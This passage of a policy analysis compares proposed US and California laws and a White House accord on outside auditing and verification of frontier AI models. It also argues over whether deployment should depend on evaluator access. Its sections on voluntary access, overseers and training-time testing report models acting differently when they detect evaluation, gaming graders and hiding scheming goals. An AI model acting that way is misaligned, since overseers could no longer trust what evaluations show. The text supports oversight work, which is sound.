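| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None, but it must publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

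#### Auditors and verifiers

Each year, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework. Some audits under the Digital Services Act were uninformative because they similarly relied on companies' own benchmarks. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

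The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. For example, it might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that even much simpler evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to.

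Auditors and verifiers would both have a right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A company could require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy or take notes. Its restrictions on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on access.

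At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot approve or cut the government's copy first. The company may redact the public version, but federal and participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days.

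The company chooses and pays both its auditor and its verifier, though payment can't depend on an audit's results. The main protection against lenient verifiers is that they lose their licence if models they have verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and the company failed to act. The bill weakens another protection, legal liability, by letting victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and only with clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would therefore face less legal risk than a careless financial auditor does.

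#### What could stop a model

The bill's one explicit condition of deployment is that a large developer must file a statement with the Under Secretary and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file it on time and still deny its auditor access. The penalty for operating without a filed statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

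The stronger power is an emergency order, which makes the FRONTIER Act a continuing duty backed by withdrawal. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who reaches this conclusion must alert the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.
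3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide.
4. If the evidence holds up, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after a fresh finding.
5. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue the final order before the provisional one expires. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

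An order could keep a model off the market until the company adds a particular safeguard. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk to issue an order, so refusing an evaluator access would not be enough by itself. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. Any loss of control over a frontier model counts, whether or not it injures anyone, and the developer has 72 hours to report it. This definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But agreeing on such definitions can take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that officials still haven't settled on what counts as a "critical" incident under a 2022 federal cybersecurity reporting law.

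#### Arguments over the bill

Supporters want one national standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules while focusing on the largest developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan decided to support the bill's earlier draft after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the idea of a market for verifiers, in which former AI engineers and insurance experts could set up firms and build a track record. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a similar system of licensed private regulators. Companies could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

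The bill's most contested part would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The ban would extend to any state rule that makes certification a condition of release or requires access to weights or source code for an audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States could still regulate what their own governments buy, so a state might replace its audit law with a purchasing requirement.

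The bill would replace these laws with something stronger in several respects, since neither California nor New York requires verification. But it would leave a gap before the federal duties begin. The audit duty starts a year after the bill becomes law, and the verification duty starts up to a year after the government licenses the first available verifier. Because officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the verification duty could easily start a year and a half after enactment.

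### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for federal law. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. According to Quartz (2026), the framework called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for companies to engage at least one qualified evaluator and publish regular risk reports. It would let federal law override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covers.

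In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft did not require evaluators to have a licence, and it let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The court test is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary can act first and the company can go to court later. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons. It would also make a quick response harder, because the government would have to assemble its evidence while the model was still running.

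Without licensing, small research groups could start work immediately, and no official could exclude an evaluator for being too critical. But the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected to its wording on state laws, which Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic would be subject to any such law, so it has an interest in the wording.

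### California's ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. It would turn SB 53 into a continuing duty, enforced by withdrawal from deployment. The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research.

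Unlike the other proposals, the bill would have the state assign the evaluators, who would work inside the companies. A company therefore could not choose a lenient evaluator or decline to invite a critical one back. But the state would need enough qualified people and would have to protect its choices from political pressure.

A California bill would require developers to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The internal-use requirement matters because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also extend incident reporting to losses of control like those of summer 2026. Companies would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at immediate risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's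 *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill as a way to reinforce safety controls. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, argues that AI could begin to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, which leaves little time for legislation. Mowshowitz lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have welcomed the bill, though they don't speak for their companies. He endorses it himself, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems.

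He also expects critics to argue that the bill favours the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. He rejects this because the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. Federal law is a more immediate threat, because the FRONTIER Act's ban on state audit rules would probably cover the embedded evaluators if Congress passed the act as written.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. The state could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, or delay the internal use of models that automate that research. Some supporters have doubts about particular provisions. One OpenAI employee, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries about limits set as a fraction of a company's computing power.

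### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

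The accord doesn't require that anyone outside the company receive those reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The text allows for later legislation, with the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said the same day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

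A pledge can take effect faster than a law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, three months after signing. The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so an auditor might start before the company being audited has settled the standards it is supposed to meet.

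AI companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. In 2023, they made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures and found that they earned about half the available points on average. A company could score low despite keeping a promise if it didn't publish the evidence, but outsiders then couldn't verify that it had kept the promise.

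### How the laws and proposals compare

| | Trigger | Who picks the evaluator | Access guaranteed | Who sees the report | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new model or a critical incident | The developer, if it wants one | None | The public sees the developer's own report, with redactions | None based on outside access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year | The developer | Yes, for the auditor | The public, under the law's publication rules | None tied to the audit |
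| FRONTIER Act: audit | Every year | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | The Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions | None tied to the audit |
| FRONTIER Act: verification | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | The developer, from licensed firms | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The government in full; the public with redactions | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
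| Anthropic's proposals | Work on models above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, with no licence required | Testing by at least one evaluator | The public, in summaries and risk reports | The government, if it convinces a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| ASSURE Act | Internal use, release or a critical incident | The state | A place inside the company | The state receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services, by emergency order |
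| White House accord | A company's signature | The company | Left to the company and its auditor | A committee of the company's board | None |

A very large developer would not violate SB 53 if, a month before a release, it refused to let an outside evaluator test its new model without safeguards. Under the White House accord, the auditor might tell the developer's board about the refusal.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would describe the refusal in its next report, and the developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order access. But the developer could release the model during the case unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The blocked test might have been the best source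 of evidence for that finding.

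## Should deployment depend on access? The argument premise by premise

A law stricter than the FRONTIER Act could make each release wait until the verifier had access. The argument for such a law has six premises:

1. Only the developer knows some of the facts that matter for safety.
2. Voluntary access doesn't reliably reveal them.
3. A rule can specify the necessary access precisely enough to tell whether the company gave it.
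4. The company can give this access without unacceptable leaks.
5. Enough competent overseers exist.
6. Deployment is the right moment to require access.

Therefore, access should be a condition of deployment.

The conclusion also depends on two things that aren't on the list. Courts and trade agreements must allow the condition, and its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks.

### Premises 1 and 2: what only the developer knows

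Brundage and colleagues hold a moderate form of the first premise. They argue that many safety-relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that public commenters named lack of access as a chief barrier to AI accountability.

One objection is that outsiders can learn a lot without special access, as the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road did. That limits the premise to facts that don't show in ordinary use. A more serious objection is that the developer may not know the facts either. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes alignment work during model development as rushed and short of resources. According to the paper, developers mostly look for faults that make the product worse, so there may be nobody checking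 whether a model hides its aims.

A company can't disclose what it hasn't found, so a duty to publish information wouldn't help here. But the evidence may still be in the company's records, where an outsider could look for it. The premise holds if it means that some facts are impossible to find without material that only the developer has. Read that way, it supports access more strongly than disclosure.

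Defenders of voluntary access can point out that it has produced findings unflattering to the company involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The joint work also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asks for. Mowshowitz criticises the limits of OpenAI's new agreements but still welcomes the agreements, because no one was forcing the company to sign.

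The reply is that voluntary access isn't reliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo, METR and even CAISI, the US government's testing body, lack the time and access for rigorous tests. A company also has the most reason to refuse access when it expects the worst findings. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work at OpenAI, so readers can learn what it couldn't examine, but not what it would have found.

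### Premise 3: specifying the access

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose. The main objection to this premise comes from their own experiments, in which the most useful combination varied with the question and the model. A fixed list could therefore require the wrong combination.

A rule could avoid this by stating what the evaluator must be able to find out and deriving the numbers from that. Suppose the rule requires a 95% chance of detecting, within 20 business days, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges. The evaluator needs about 30,000 queries, or 1,070 a day over 28 calendar days. If each trial is an hour-long agent task, the evaluator must be able to run 45 at once. A judge could compare these figures with the evaluator's log of requests and replies.

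Access to people is harder to specify. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. A rule can require an engineer to reply within two working days, and a fine can deter false answers, but neither can make the engineer volunteer something the auditor didn't know to ask about. The premise is therefore true of interfaces and records, but only partly true of conversations.

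### Premise 4: keeping secrets

In its article on training runs, Apollo Research distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk. An AI company can protect it by having evaluators work on the company's own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Other secrets, such as a better training algorithm, fit into a few sentences. No technical measure can make an evaluator forget one of these, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

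This is a serious objection to deep access, and a legal requirement would mean more people know such secrets. Apollo replies that other industries manage a similar risk. Chip factories, for example, make chips designed by competing clients.

Apollo also suggests ways to start with less exposure. Evaluators could study an old training run, whose secrets are worth less, or only the data used between two versions of a model that behave differently. The company could also run the evaluator's analysis itself and return only the scores. The evaluator learns less in each case, and results from an old run may not apply to a new model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that evaluators also have secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

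Whether a leak is "unacceptable" also depends on who would suffer from it. A leaked algorithm mainly costs the company money, though it could also speed up competitors' work on dangerous abilities. Stolen weights could give criminals a dangerous model. A law could allow some risk of algorithms leaking while requiring the weights to stay on the company's servers.

### Premise 5: enough competent overseers

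Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. By this standard, the six-person teams from METR and Apollo are far too small to audit a whole frontier developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, calls outside assessment "relatively nascent". It sees outside assessors as a complement to internal teams, which know their systems much better.

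Apollo replies that evaluators don't need to match the developer's staff in everything. They can specialise in problems that developers have little commercial reason to study, and apply what they learn at several companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia or use subcontractors. A legal requirement would also give people a reason to train as auditors, but if it took effect too early, companies would face poor audits or long queues.

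Even with more staff, auditors could grow too close to the company they audit. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly would make friendships less of a problem, but each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

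Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length and more critically. An evaluator who uses an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

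Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't help anticipate new problems. He says that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, and that researchers don't know how to solve this.

On this evidence, there aren't enough overseers to examine every frontier model in depth, though there may be enough for shallower checks at a few companies.

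### Premise 6: the case against testing only the final version

Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model miss harm from internal use and failures in the company's procedures, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Apollo's article on training runs adds an argument about scheming, by which it means that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can pass a final test only if both of these conditions hold:

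- It chooses its moments well, and avoids obvious misbehaviour while its developers can still stop it.
- Its reasoning is so hard to understand that testers can't predict what it would do in other situations.

During training, one of these conditions may not hold yet. For example, a model might at first write that it is pleasing the grader to protect its own goals, then stop writing this but keep the goals. An evaluator could see this warning only by testing the earlier version of the model.

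Developers might remove the warning by accident. When they notice alarming reasoning, they might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many rounds they may have selected a model for how its reasoning looks. To detect this, Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review a record of the developer's corrections. The record would expose fewer secrets than the training data, but nobody yet knows how much correction it takes to remove the warning.

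Apollo hopes to do this work itself, and it admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It also writes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. The attack on Hugging Face better supports a narrower claim, that a requirement applying only on release can come too late, because the attack happened during an internal test.

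A defender of the premise can reply that a regulator still has the most leverage at release. Before approving a medicine, regulators examine trials that began years earlier, and an AI regulator could likewise ask for evidence from training. This answers the concern about warnings that disappear, provided the company kept the records. It doesn't help with models that the company never releases, for which the requirement would have to apply before internal use or at set points in training.

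### Legal limits on compelled access

#### Publishing information

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

| Standard | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | The law rarely survives |
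| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and asks for no more than necessary | The law can survive |
| The most lenient review, for some commercial speech | It asks for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and isn't unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge can depend on what information it requires. On 9 November 2026, a federal appeals court in San Francisco let California require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court thought the blocked requirements probably violated the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core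 California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). By analogy, a duty to publish the computing power used in training is probably legally safer than a duty to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements.

The same appeals court is considering xAI's attempt to block a California law, AB 2013, that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A lower court refused to block the law in March. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling with much wider effects. Confidential access for auditors might survive such a ruling, since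 it doesn't require the company to publish anything.

*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's other argument, that forcing it to disclose trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Confidential access is less vulnerable to this objection too, because a secret keeps most of its value if only an auditor learns it. A 1984 precedent on pesticide licences also helps. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a company has no Fifth Amendment claim over data it submits for a licence if it knew in advance that the government might disclose them.

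#### Inspecting companies

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, a hotel owner who refuses to show an officer the guest register must have a chance to get the demand reviewed by a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

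Business groups want to keep this exception narrow, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* shows. In its brief in *Thompson v. Wilson*, the Liberty Justice Center, a libertarian law group, attacks a rule that requires continuous GPS tracking of lobster boats. An AI company could make a similar objection to a permanent data link. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that making cloud companies hand over AI developers' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the developers have encrypted it.

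A law can answer much of this objection by letting the company go to a judge before it has to pay a fine. The model could stay in use during the case if access were a continuing duty. If access were a condition of release, the model would stay off the market until the judge decided, and a court might regard that wait as a penalty in itself.

#### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that such clauses obstruct AI audits that need the code. In a study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Irion warned that a proposed World Trade Organization rule could conflict with certifying high-risk AI before sale and with "always-on" supervision through a live interface. Either practice would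 have to fit within trade law's general exceptions.

Many agreements have exceptions for public authorities, but EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, thinks the clauses could still severely limit EU audits. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, criticises the India-EU agreement for restricting access to source code without requiring companies to preserve logs. Public buyers are in a stronger position because the EU's agreements with Japan and the UK allow companies to give access to source code voluntarily, for instance to win a government contract (Sanchez-Graells, *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*).

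A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for queries, logs and interviews instead of code. But it would then lose some evidence, such as code showing whether the company's monitoring software contains a deliberate gap.

### Delay, large firms and false reassurance

The length of the delay depends on premise 5. Suppose there are ten qualified teams and each release takes one team four months. The teams can then examine 30 releases a year. If developers want to release 40, ten are still waiting at the end of the first year, and examining those would take all ten teams another four months. Checks during training would shorten the wait because, as Apollo notes, they can run alongside it instead of afterward.

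A fixed cost hurts small companies most. Brundage estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 30% to 60% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $1 million, but at most 0.003% for one that brings in $20 billion. Three people who commented to the NTIA proposed that audit duties become stricter as a company grows. Thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would spare start-ups, but a mid-sized company just above a threshold could still struggle, especially if larger rivals had already hired the best auditors.

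False reassurance is harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and Volkswagen's cars had valid certificates while they exceeded emissions limits. If customers and regulators treat approval as proof of safety, they may take later warnings less seriously. The approval could at least list what the evaluator was unable to examine and when the findings expire.

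### Four test cases

If a developer updated its model every day and every version needed approval, it would produce 28 more versions while an evaluator spent 20 business days on one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing when the risk has probably increased, for example when a model surpasses the previous best, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, or when other people's work lets users get more out of the model. In the last case, a model can need a new test even though its developer has changed nothing.

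Small changes can also add up. If each update made a harmful behaviour 1% more common, no single update would look significant, but after 200 updates the behaviour would be about seven times as common. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one an outsider tested, rather than with the previous version.

A company might grant an evaluator an interface but slow it down. If the release has to wait for the evaluator, the delay costs the company sales. Under a continuing duty to provide access, the company benefits from the delay because customers are already using the model. The law would lose this advantage of a condition before release if it let a release go ahead whenever the evaluator missed a deadline, as OpenAI proposed for tests by CAISI. A better rule would start counting the evaluator's time only once the interface had reached the required speed.

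Premise 1 is weaker for an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, because outsiders can study the weights without permission, though they still can't see the training data or the company's internal tests. But the case for acting before release is stronger, because no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, a continuing duty to provide access would do little if it were enforced by withdrawing the model. Any evaluation would also have to include fine-tuning, since users can remove the safeguards that way. After release, logs are on users' machines, so the developer can't provide access to them.

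A small firm that builds a CV-sorting agent on another company's model may have no access to that model's weights or training records. If the law required the small firm to provide them, the larger company could keep the agent off the market by refusing to share them. The small firm does control the agent's instructions, tools and logs, and these can change what the system is able to do. Each company should therefore be responsible for the evidence it holds. The model's developer would arrange one audit that all its business customers could rely on, and the small firm would be responsible for what it had added.

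### What follows if a premise fails

| If this turns out to be false | A weaker conclusion that survives |
|---|---|
| Only the developer holds important evidence | Protect outsiders who test public products from lawsuits |
| Voluntary access is unreliable | Make companies publish the terms of the access they give |
| A rule can specify the access | Let a regulator decide case by case, with appeal to a court |
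| Leaks are tolerable | Limit outsiders to shallower access, or to work on the company's premises |
| Enough overseers exist | Impose a continuing duty and inspect a random sample |
| Deployment is the right moment | Start the duty during training and apply it to internal use |

Random inspection can work with few staff. If overseers can examine only ten of 40 releases a year and choose them at random, each release has a 25% chance of being examined, but a company with four of the 40 has a 70% chance of having at least one examined. The company then has a reason to keep good records for all four, provided that it can't predict which releases will be chosen and the penalty for bad records is high enough.
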